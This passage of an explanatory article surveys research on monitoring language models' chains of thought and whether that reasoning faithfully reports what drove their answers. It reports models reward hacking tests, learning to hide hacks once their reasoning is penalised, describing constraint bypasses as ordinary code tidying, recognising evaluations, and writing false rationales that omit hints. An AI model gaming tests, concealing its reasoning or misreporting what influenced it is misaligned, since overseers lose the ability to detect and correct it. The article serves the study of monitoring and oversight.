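AI agents write far more than people can read, so other models do most of the reading. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a reasoning model that earned rewards during training when its programs passed a set of tests. The model sometimes passed them without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. It could be open about this in its chain of thought, where it wrote phrases such as "Let's hack".

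Researchers asked GPT-4o to look for reward hacking by a stronger model. In a summary quoted in thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique*, they wrote that reading the chain of thought could be "far more accurate than action-only monitoring". GPT-4o could monitor the stronger model probably because recognising a stated plan to get around the tests takes less skill than writing the program.

Guan and colleagues later built a broader set of evaluations, which OpenAI now uses on its new models. A model performs a task, and a monitor then answers a question about what the model did. There are three kinds of question:

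- Did a change that the testers made, such as adding a hint, influence the answer?
- Which steps did the model take, on a problem that has only a few possible solutions? A mathematics problem might require a particular theorem, for example.
- Does the model's output have a property that the testers can measure independently, such as reward hacking in a piece of code?

OpenAI's score for these evaluations accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The basic version multiplies the share of true cases the monitor flags by the share of other cases it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0, or zero, and one that guesses at random scores at most 0.25.

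OpenAI reports that monitors that can read the reasoning do substantially better on these evaluations than monitors that see only actions, as Guan and colleagues had also found. Scores also tend to rise as models write longer chains of thought. A developer may therefore be able to make a model easier to monitor by having it write more, but this takes more computing power, and the monitoring itself adds to that. OpenAI checks all of Astra's work that involves tools, such as running code or browsing the web, and describes the computing power required as "significant".

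A monitor's success doesn't prove that the reasoning helped it. In the experiment behind the AI tutor example, the model gave the supposed expert's wrong answer whenever it was swayed and the correct answer otherwise. The monitor had the answer key, so it could have sorted all 22 cases without reading the reasoning. Davies and Bearman therefore want developers to report "uplift", or how much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with the model's actions alone. If uplift falls to zero, developers have little reason to make sacrifices to preserve the chain of thought.

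### Judges that accept a wrong argument

Looking for signs of cheating is easier than judging whether a technical argument is right. Li and colleagues tested the harder task on code that might contain a security flaw. Three open-weight models had to decide whether there was a flaw, what type it was and whether an attacker could exploit it. A panel of three OpenAI models then judged each analysis, with access to the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer.

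They still did badly. For one of the models, DeepSeek-14B, the panel's verdict matched the human one in 42% of cases, while calling every analysis correct would have matched it in 53%. The table combines the results for all three models.

| Human verdict | Panel: incorrect | Panel: partly correct | Panel: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect (34) | 4 | 27 | 3 |
| Partly correct (35) | 3 | 25 | 7 |
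| Correct (102) | 18 | 26 | 58 |

The panel labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses incorrect, and 18 of the 25 analyses it rejected outright were correct. Its approval was more informative, since people judged 85% of the analyses it approved correct, compared with 60% of all the analyses.

One of the mistakes was about a program that joins two copies of a piece of text. In the programming language C, a null character marks the end of a piece of text. The program used the function strlen to count the characters before the null, reserved twice that much space plus one byte for a final null, and then copied the text in with the functions strcpy and strcat. The model wrote that a null in the middle of the text would make strlen count too few characters, so the copies would overflow the space. Such an overflow can let an attacker take over a program.

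Suppose the text is "cat", then a null, then "dog". The function strlen stops at the null and counts 3 characters, so the program reserves 7 bytes. The copying functions, strcpy and strcat, stop at the same null. They write "cat" twice, which takes 6 bytes, and then a final null, which takes the seventh. The result fits unless the text is so long that the size calculation goes wrong. The model's analysis was right that strlen stops early but missed that strcpy and strcat do too, so "dog" is never copied. All three judges accepted the analysis, and two human reviewers rejected it.

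A programmer who trusted the panel would waste time repairing a flaw that doesn't exist. Li and colleagues warn that people could misread this kind of monitor error as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. Developers might then train models to write more when they need better monitors.

The panel's error rates are probably not typical, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose a test set in which monitor errors were common. The judges were also older models. A second panel, with models from three companies, was better at separating correct analyses from the rest, although one of the three often returned no usable verdict. But the task was feasible. An independent expert with the same material agreed moderately well with the original human reviewer, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the panel's agreement with either of them was about 0.15. Stricter instructions,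 which required the panel to quote code to support each part of its verdict, only made it reject or downgrade almost everything.

Better monitors may well fix this. Li and colleagues name GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 as likely candidates. They add that if monitors become better than people at such work, human verdicts will no longer be good enough to test them. Researchers will then need another way to establish the truth, such as running the supposed attack to see whether it works.

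### Why penalising the text can backfire

Baker and colleagues lowered a model's reward whenever a monitor found reward hacking in its chain of thought. A little of this training made the model more capable and better behaved. After too much, the model still hacked at a significant rate, but its chain of thought no longer showed the intention to hack.

Suppose, for example, that a model earns 1 point for passing the tests and loses 0.6 points if its reasoning mentions a shortcut. If it can solve the problem properly half the time, honest attempts earn 0.5 points on average. A shortcut earns 0.4 points if the model mentions it and 1 point if it doesn't.

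Early in training, the model's reasoning mentions nearly all the shortcuts it takes, so the penalty makes honest work the better option. But what the model writes varies from run to run, and sometimes it takes a shortcut without mentioning it and keeps the full reward. Training then makes unmentioned shortcuts more common. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it applies only to shortcuts the model mentions. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because the developers have rewarded unmentioned shortcuts more than honest work.

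Google found the same pattern in a training run where a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking appeared 61% less often in the reasoning over the course of training, while features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

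To see what this means in numbers, take 100 shortcuts at the start and assume that the total rose by the same 26%.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On that assumption, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled while the number of mentioned ones hardly changed. The 61% fall is in how often those words appeared. It is much larger than the fall in mentioned shortcuts, apparently because the model also wrote less about the shortcuts it did mention. Anyone who judged the penalty by that figure would have thought it was working well, though the model was taking more shortcuts than before.

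The run was small and didn't contribute to any model that Google released, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger runs. Google also did a similar run "after thought visibility was removed", which presumably means that whatever set the rewards could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, so the penalty, rather than training in general, probably caused the decline. After the penalty, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks in its reasoning, so the reasoning remained worth reading.

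The practical lesson is to read a model's written reasoning but not to reward or punish what it contains, which is now Google's policy. Developers who follow this policy give up a training method that improves behaviour when used lightly, because it is hard to tell when they are using it too much. Baker and colleagues called this sacrifice a "monitorability tax".

### GPT-6 Astra writes less down

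A chain of thought can become less informative even when nobody penalises it. OpenAI ran Guan and colleagues' evaluations on GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. Astra's chains of thought were less monitorable than Sol's at most lengths, although the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. Most of the decline came from Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often lacked the evidence a monitor needs and were sometimes empty or nearly empty. At a medium reasoning setting, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower on almost every test.

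In a health test that involved a patient's opinion, a change the testers made shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of the change. Longer reasoning didn't fix this. Astra's final answers mentioned the change more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the answers did better with Astra. A model's answer may sometimes reveal more about what influenced it than its reasoning does, contrary to what the developer expects.

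In a coding test where the model could succeed only by getting around a restriction, Sol's reasoning tended to describe doing so as bypassing the constraint, while Astra's often described it as ordinary tidying of the code. Astra's wording made the monitor less likely to object, though OpenAI doesn't think the wording is necessarily deliberate.

Some differences in the scores did not reflect real differences between the models. Sol lost points in the same coding test because its reasoning described hacks that it had tried and then undone, and the monitor flagged some of this work as cheating. A model that writes down everything it considers will set off more false alarms. In one sabotage exercise, Astra's actions were easier to catch than Sol's only because Astra hid them less well. The score measures how much a monitor can detect, so a model can score higher because it is worse at hiding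 its actions.

Astra's actions alone were generally more revealing than Sol's, but a monitor that saw both actions and reasoning still did worse overall on Astra than on Sol. OpenAI expects actions alone to reveal many kinds of highly destructive behaviour. They are less useful when a model might be underperforming on purpose, and losing the reasoning matters most in these cases, because a deliberate failure can look the same as an unintended one.

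OpenAI is still investigating why Astra has more control than Sol over its chain of thought. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought during training, and it has noticed that the change coincides with Astra's greater ability to work without written reasoning. If that ability is the cause, avoiding direct pressure won't be enough to keep the chain of thought informative. However, OpenAI has seen no evidence of Astra hiding reasoning in text that seems to be about something else, so tasks hard enough to require written reasoning should still produce some that a monitor can examine.

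OpenAI released Astra anyway, because its other tests suggested that the model follows security and safety restrictions better than Sol does. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on the kind of alignment tests that Apollo found hard to interpret because Astra so often recognised them as tests. OpenAI says that if monitorability keeps falling like this, it would probably soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It has promised not to let monitoring worsen past some limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

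Other companies report similar problems. Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models, and that Google calls Gemini 4 Argon's monitorability "more challenging compared to past models", though it still finds the text legible and informative. The companies are hard to compare because they use different tests, most of which are private.

Davies and Bearman want every developer to report five things: whether qualified outsiders can see the raw text and relevant details of the model's design, how easily people can read the text, how faithful it is, how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor, and how much reading the text helps. They checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had disclosed up to mid-October 2026 and found that no company had reported all five, but each item had been reported by at least one. They hoped that publishing such figures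 would embarrass companies into keeping their models' reasoning readable. Embarrassment may not be enough, since OpenAI published its own unfavourable results for Astra and released the model on the same day.

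## Whether models report what influenced their answers

A bank that screens loan applications with a language model may want to know whether an applicant's nationality affects the decision. Reading the model's reasoning would reliably show this only if the model mentions nationality whenever it makes a difference. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a search for factors that influence hiring, loan and university admission decisions without being mentioned. The search identifies features of an application that change a model's decisions more than chance would, then sets aside any that the chain of thought mentions, leaving biases that someone could miss even after reading all of the reasoning.

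### The hint test

With a real loan application, nobody knows for certain what influenced the decision, so there is nothing to compare the stated reasons with. The hint test gets around this by planting an influence:

1. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor chose it.
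3. They keep only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. They count how often the model's reasoning mentions the hint in those cases.

Suppose researchers ask a model 100 questions with a hint added to each. The hint changes 40 answers, and the model's reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40. The acknowledgement rate is 10/40, or 25%. The other 60 questions don't count because the hint didn't change the answers, so there was no influence to report.

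Some of the 40 answers might have changed anyway, since a model can answer the same question differently on a second try. Researchers can estimate how many by looking at switches to options that nobody hinted at. If each question has four options, two remain after setting aside the original answer and the hinted one. If 8 of the 100 answers moved to one of those two, that is 4 per option, so chance alone probably moved about 4 answers to the hinted option as well. The hint then really changed only 36 answers, and the rate rises to 10/36, or about 28%. In general,

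corrected rate = raw rate / (1 − q / ((n − 2) × p)),

where n is the number of options, p is the share of answers that move to the hinted option, and q is the share that move to any other option.

This correction assumes that random switches spread evenly over the options, which is doubtful when the hint is correct. A correct hint can only change an answer that was wrong at first, and models often get such questions right on a second try without a hint. In one check, Claude Opus 4.1 did so about 31% of the time.

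Newer tests use other safeguards. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) asks each question four more times without the hint, and treats the hint as influential only if the hinted answer appears in at most one of those four attempts. *CRoS* (2026) uses only wrong hints, on questions the model first answered correctly. Its questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

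### How often models mention the hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. In one experiment, they reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked whatever option was in that position. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and the models' explanations never mentioned the ordering.

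In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, averaged over several kinds of hint. The chains of thought that left the hint out were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

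The researchers then trained Claude to make more use of its chain of thought on hard maths and coding problems. It acknowledged the hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, they rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, yet in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote a false rationale instead. In Anthropic's example, a medical question about what increases cancer risk comes with a hint that wrongly points to fish, and the model writes a long argument that fish increases the risk.

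Later tests found that models acknowledged hints much more often. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 questions with six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of the cases Young could judge from the text, and the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of those. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the variation.

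One of the 12 was DeepSeek-R1, which scored almost twice as high as it had at Anthropic. James Chua and Owain Evans had got another figure for it in 2025. (They also tested DeepSeek-V3, which isn't trained to reason at length, and it mentioned hints only 7% of the time.)

| Test of DeepSeek-R1 | Acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | 59% |
| Young, with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 74.8% |
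| Young, with a keyword search and a panel of three other models | 94.8% |

Young's hints were more explicit than Chen's, which may have made the model more likely to mention them in its reasoning, and the model may have changed between the tests. But the last two rows describe the same responses, so neither factor explains the difference between them. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), three ways of judging the 10,276 cases gave overall faithfulness rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%.

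The methods disagree mainly about what counts as acknowledging a hint. Suppose a chain of thought notes that the professor chose B, then argues for B purely on chemical grounds. A keyword search counts that as a mention. Claude Sonnet 4 might well reject it, because it had to judge whether the text treated the hint as a reason for the answer. Among the hints that cited a professor, the more lenient method accepted 883 cases that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet accepted 2 that the lenient method rejected. The choice of method can also reverse a comparison between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 under the lenient method and seventh under Sonnet. An acknowledgement rate is therefore hard to interpret without the judge's instructions, and rates from different studies are hardly comparable.

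Anthropic has said that its newer models use such hints too rarely for the test to be informative. Researchers who repeated Chen's test in 2026 on 30 models, including recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, found that this was only partly true. The newer Claude models followed wrong hints less often than older ones, but still did so. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. However, the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models in the test show only a summary of their reasoning. The raw reasoning may mention a hint that the summary leaves out, so these results can't be compared with the older ones. DeepSeek-R1's rate also depended on which model judged its reasoning. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, the rate was close to Chen's 39%, but the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same text far more faithful.

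### Which hints go unmentioned

The kind of hint makes a large difference. The table gives Young's results for the five kinds he could judge from the text.

| What the hint says | Answers it changed | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to the lenient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
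| A metadata tag gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By Sonnet's standard, models were least likely to acknowledge social pressure and most likely to acknowledge hints that involved breaking rules. Chen's results don't support this pattern, which would make it easier to monitor models for cheating. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's acknowledgement rate was 41%, above its average, while DeepSeek-R1's was 19%, about half its average. Results may also differ for hints that take some computation to use, since *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* finds that models follow them little more often than chance would predict.

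Whether a hint is right also affects whether the model reports it. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested the model on 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. The helpful hints still seem to have influenced the model, because it rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had one.

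The 2026 replication found the same pattern in all 30 models, with a typical gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap came from questions that the models could get right without help. When the researchers excluded every question that a model ever answered correctly in repeated attempts without a hint, the gap shrank to 19 points. Models probably mention wrong hints more often because wrong hints conflict with the rest of the reasoning and need explaining, while right hints fit in without explanation.

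This makes tests that use only wrong hints, like Young's, a rather favourable case. A loan applicant's nationality, by contrast, doesn't contradict anything else in the file. If a model relies on it, the application will often contain enough other, acceptable reasons for the same decision, and the model can list those instead.

### What models say when asked

Asking a model what influenced its answer may reveal influences that its reasoning left out. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) put wrong hints into questions for 11 models, then asked whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced them. The models' original reasoning mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials, but when asked afterward, they reported noticing it in 99.4%. Mehta concludes that models see hints and deliberately leave them out.

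The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. The 20.7% covers all trials, including the many in which the model ignored the hint. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered that GDP stands for gross domestic product, although a tag marked another option as verified. The tag played no part in the answer, so there was no need to mention it in the reasoning. The wording of the follow-up question also makes a yes more likely. When Mehta instructed models to check for hints in questions that contained none, they reported one in 68.2% of 220 trials. Asking for disclosure in advance can also do harm. With the same instruction on questions that contained a wrong hint, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7% and models followed the hint more often.

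A model's later reply also comes from a new computation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that this computation is not guaranteed to draw on whatever produced the answer. The model may construct a plausible story from the answer alone.

In a stricter test, Zhou and colleagues told 11 leading models to end each answer with a line stating which supplied information the answer relied on, or "none". They then removed the user's suggestion to see whether the answer changed, and compared the result with that line. Nine of the models named the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed the answer. The other two named it more often, but they also named it when it had made no difference. GPT-5 mini, for example, named it in 71% of the cases where it mattered and 65% of those where it didn't, so its statement was almost no help in telling the two apart.

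Zhou and colleagues score a model by averaging the share of influential suggestions it names and the share of uninfluential ones it leaves out. GPT-5.5 named 55% of the influential suggestions and left out 77% of the uninfluential ones, for a score of 66%. None of the 11 models scored higher. Guessing would score 50%, as would always answering "none".

Training can make models' reports of what influenced their answers more accurate. Zhou and colleagues took four open models' own answers, rewrote only the final line to make it true, and trained the models on the edited answers. The models' scores rose to between 85% and 90%. A model trained this way has learned to predict whether its answer depended on the suggestion. It may not be observing its own reasoning, but the prediction would be useful enough for a user. In a wider test with several types of information, the predictions were still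 wrong in about one response in six.

### When the reasoning mentions a hint and the answer doesn't

Many users see only the final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases where one of 12 open-weight models gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested, and searched both the reasoning and the final answer for words related to the hint.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
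|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 3,402 | 5,820 |
| Reasoning doesn't mention it | 48 | 1,236 |

In 55.4% of all cases, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, which is 63% of the cases where the reasoning mentioned it. Someone who read only the answers would have found a mention in about a third of cases, compared with 88% for someone who read the reasoning.

OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its 819 answers, while Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it in the reasoning but not the answer in only 19.6% of cases. Models that followed a professor mentioned the professor in both the reasoning and the answer 58.8% of the time, but when they followed an answer that someone had obtained without authorisation, they mentioned it only in the reasoning in 62.7% of cases.

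The word searches may overstate the gap between chains of thought and answers, because the search terms included common words such as "source" and "evaluation". A chain of thought runs to thousands of words, so it is more likely than a short answer to contain one of these terms by chance. Some gap probably remains, though, because GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned a hint in an answer.

Zhou and colleagues trained a model to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning, but the training didn't carry over to its final answers. The model scored 74% in its reasoning and 50% in its answers, which is no better than guessing. Developers who want users to know about an influence apparently have to train the model to acknowledge it in the answer itself.

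### Contradictions without a planted hint

All of these tests plant a cue that ordinary questions don't contain. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting a cue. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that differ only in the order of two things, so the correct answer is "yes" for exactly one question in each pair.

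In one pair of questions, researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered no. It said no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and to the second in 126 of 200. Someone who saw only one of these arguments might find it convincing.

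The researchers counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model had to answer one question correctly at least 50 percentage points more often than the other. Its answers to similar questions also had to lean towards yes or towards no, and the correct answer to the question it did worse on had to go against that lean. GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%. Reasoning models had much lower rates, with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

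These figures can't be compared directly with Claude's 75% omission rate in Chen's test, because the two have different denominators. Chen counted only answers that a hint had changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair, including those where no lean affected the outcome. If a lean towards "no" decided 20 pairs out of 1,000 and the model never mentioned it, Arcuschin's method would give a rate of 2%, even though the model had omitted the influence in all 20 cases. The low rates suggest that this kind of bias rarely decides an answer, but they don't show that a model would report it when it does.

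The cause of the contradictions is also less certain, because nobody planted it. The order of the words may lead a model to recall different facts, and its written reasoning may then accurately reflect how it reached its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this possible but think rationalisation is more likely. The models sometimes cited different release dates for the same film, which let them keep the same answer, and the researchers found that a model's activations partly encoded its lean towards an answer before it had written any reasoning. They call the evidence preliminary.

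### Omission or falsehood

The most serious objection to the hint test comes from Zaman and Srivastava (2026), who argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the test mistakes incomplete accounts for unfaithful ones. A network does many things at once, and any account of it in sentences has to leave most of them out. A chain of thought that doesn't mention the professor may still accurately describe the part of the reasoning it covers.

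If omissions are a matter of selection, they reasoned, the hint should turn up in some of a model's attempts. They took 128 samples of each response, kept those that gave the hinted answer, and calculated the chance that at least one of k samples mentions the hint. If c of n samples mention it, that chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, it reached nearly 90% with 16 samples.

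A model could reach that figure while leaving the hint out of 87% of its responses. If each sample has a 13.4% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.866^16, or about 90%. For two less conversational hints, a metadata tag and a pattern of black squares marking the answer, extra samples hardly helped the small models. By Zaman and Srivastava's reasoning, the small models' omissions on these hints look like real unfaithfulness. Only Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, improved steadily with more samples on all three kinds of hint.

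They take the difference between hints as evidence that sampling does more than select lucky runs. But a mention rate close to zero stays close to zero after 16 samples, so the flat curves may only mean that the models almost never mention those hints.

Their second argument is stronger. They measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasoning, even when the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives option B a 10% probability when given the plain question and the reasoning it wrote for that question. Adding the hint but keeping the same reasoning raises the probability to 30%, so the direct effect is 20 points. Leaving the hint out but using the reasoning the model wrote when given the hint raises the probability from 10% to 35%, so the effect through the text is 25 points. With the professor hint, the effect through the text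 was clearly above zero for all three small models they tested, and sometimes larger than the direct effect.

The reasoning in those cases helped produce the answer, but it could still mislead a reader about where the answer came from. An argument that fish causes cancer may well make a model more likely to answer "fish", though the model may have written that argument only because of the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava are responding to a paper by Barez and colleagues, who accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Barez and colleagues think a chain of thought should include the factors that were causally important, but need not record every computation. By that standard, omitting a hint is a serious gap, because the test counts only hints that changed the answer. They also consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous.

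Both sides have a point, because the acknowledgement rate combines two kinds of response. Some chains of thought give sound reasons but leave out the hint, and "incomplete" describes those fairly. Others contain invented steps, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku couldn't compute a cosine and made up a value by working backwards from a suggested answer. Nobody has established how many of the omissions are of each kind.

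### Reading a single sample

If Zaman and Srivastava are right and every omission is just incompleteness, readers could put more trust in what a chain of thought contains. They still couldn't infer much from what it leaves out, because they normally see only one sample, and another might mention the omitted influence.

In the example with 100 questions, the hint changed 40 answers. If a model never mentions a hint that had no effect, how much a reader can infer when it doesn't mention the hint depends on how often it mentions hints that did change its answer.

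| Acknowledgement rate | Responses that don't mention the hint | Of these, answers the hint changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90 | 30 | 33% |
| 39% | 84 | 24 | 29% |
| 70% | 72 | 12 | 17% |
| 90% | 64 | 4 | 6% |

If a reader knows beforehand that there is a 40% chance the hint changed a given answer, a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint lowers that chance only to 33%, assuming the model mentions hints it used as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet does. The figure is the same whether the model left the hint out through compression or for a worse reason.

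A bank could ask for 16 samples of each loan decision instead of one. If each sample had a 25% chance of mentioning the influence of the applicant's nationality, at least one would almost certainly do so, but if the chance were 1%, there would be an 85% chance that none did. A mention in one of these samples would show only that nationality can affect the model's decisions, not that it affected the decision the applicant received, which came from a different run.

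If the bank already suspects that nationality influences the model, it has a better test than reading the model's stated reasons. It can change only the nationality on the application, run the model repeatedly on both versions and compare the decisions. Stated reasons would be most valuable for revealing influences that nobody has thought to test, but the bank learns very little about those influences from one chain of thought that doesn't mention them.

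## Whether answers depend on the steps a model writes

An applicant's nationality can influence a model's decision without appearing in its reasoning. Steps that the model needs to write out to reach its answer are harder to omit. Similarly, a person can say what 7 × 8 is without writing anything, and if asked how she knew, she may make up an explanation. To multiply 4,657 by 3,286, she probably needs paper, and the partial products will be on it because she needs them to finish.

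In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues drew a similar distinction for language models. Some written steps are part of the computation, because the model can't do the task in one forward pass. Others justify an answer the model has already reached. Only the first kind must contain the information the answer depends on. With the second kind, the model can give the same answer whether it writes a true reason, a false one or none.

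METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* recommends thinking of a chain of thought more as a scratchpad for tasks that require memory or planning than as a story about how the model reasoned. But a scratchpad doesn't have to contain anything beyond the working. When someone multiplies by hand, the partial products on the page don't show why they wanted the answer. Similarly, a model that has to write out a plan may not have to write out why it prefers that plan.

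### Deleting and corrupting steps

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models depended on their written reasoning. They cut a chain of thought short or put a mistake into it, then checked whether the model's answer changed. The answer often stayed the same, which suggests that models sometimes settle on an answer well before they finish writing. Suppose a model writes ten sentences of reasoning for each of 100 questions, and in 90 cases it gives the same answer when researchers stop it after three. The last seven sentences then changed the answer in only 10 cases.

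Measuring faithfulness by how much an answer depends on the text can make a capable model look unfaithful, a problem reflected in the title of Bentham, Stringham and Marasović's (2024) *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*. A model that can answer correctly without reasoning will keep its answer when researchers damage the reasoning. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, also found that the text's influence on an answer doesn't always match its faithfulness. The invented argument about fish and cancer may have influenced the answer without being faithful.

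### The 486 medical questions

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) ran a finer version of the test on 16 models. They removed one sentence of reasoning at a time, gave the model the rest and asked for the answer again. In one example, a 61-year-old man has mottled skin on his feet, a kidney injury and a raised count of one type of white blood cell two weeks after a heart catheterisation. The model lists these findings and concludes that cholesterol crystals have blocked his small blood vessels.

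Claude Opus 4.6-R answered 486 medical questions like this one and got 93.4% of them right. Only 1.7% of step removals changed its answer. The responses had 5.8 steps on average, so at most about one answer in ten depended on any single step. Basu and Chakraborty call Claude's reasoning decorative.

A model's answer could also stay the same after someone removes a step because the remaining steps support it too. A doctor might base a diagnosis on mottled skin, kidney injury and a recent catheterisation, all of which point to the same condition. She would probably keep her diagnosis if someone crossed out one of these findings, even though she had used all three to reach it.

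Basu and Chakraborty argue that redundancy can't explain such low figures, but their argument reverses an inequality. They reason that if a model has k separate routes to an answer, each enough on its own, the share of steps that matter is at most 1/k. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive, only 0.1% of its steps mattered. They conclude that it would need at least 1,000 routes, which would be absurd for such a simple judgment. But if 0.001 is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1,000 and could be as low as two. If two routes share no steps, removing any one step leaves the other route intact, so the answer never changes. For Claude's medical answers, the same formula allows any number of routes up to about 59.

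Claude could also ignore the remaining steps and work out the diagnosis again, because the test prompts include the original question. Or, in the example, it could copy the diagnosis from the last step, which is still there when the third step is removed. In either case, an unchanged answer doesn't show that the missing step played no part the first time.

Recomputation would still be a problem for anyone who relies on the written steps. If Claude can find the diagnosis from the question alone, it didn't need to write the steps, and they may leave out things that influenced the diagnosis.

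Removing several steps together, or all of them, would help to separate these explanations. When one step was removed from the reasoning of Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, its answers to maths problems changed only 1.4% of the time. But it got 96% of the problems right with written reasoning and 2% when told to answer directly. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that writing helps Kimi but that the particular steps are interchangeable. A simpler possibility is that the remaining steps still contain the result when one is removed.

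Another of their experiments supports the redundancy explanation. They wrote short reviews with either a single clue to the reviewer's opinion or several that conflicted, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. Removing a step changed Claude's answer 3% of the time with a single clue and 35% with conflicting ones. So Claude uses individual steps in some cases, and the figure for medicine may be low partly because most of the evidence in the exam questions agrees.

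The highest scores in the study need as much caution as the lowest. Removing a step changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 88% of the time on film reviews, and Basu and Chakraborty take this as a sign that training with rewards produces genuine reasoning. But when o4-mini saw the review and just one of its steps, it gave its original answer only 1.6% of the time, while random guessing between "positive" and "negative" would have matched it 50% of the time. The scoring program probably couldn't read an answer in many of the replies. Such faults can greatly change the results. On a news-sorting task, an early version of the program reported that 73% of Claude's steps mattered, but the corrected figure was 3.5%.

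### Predicting the answer before the model writes it

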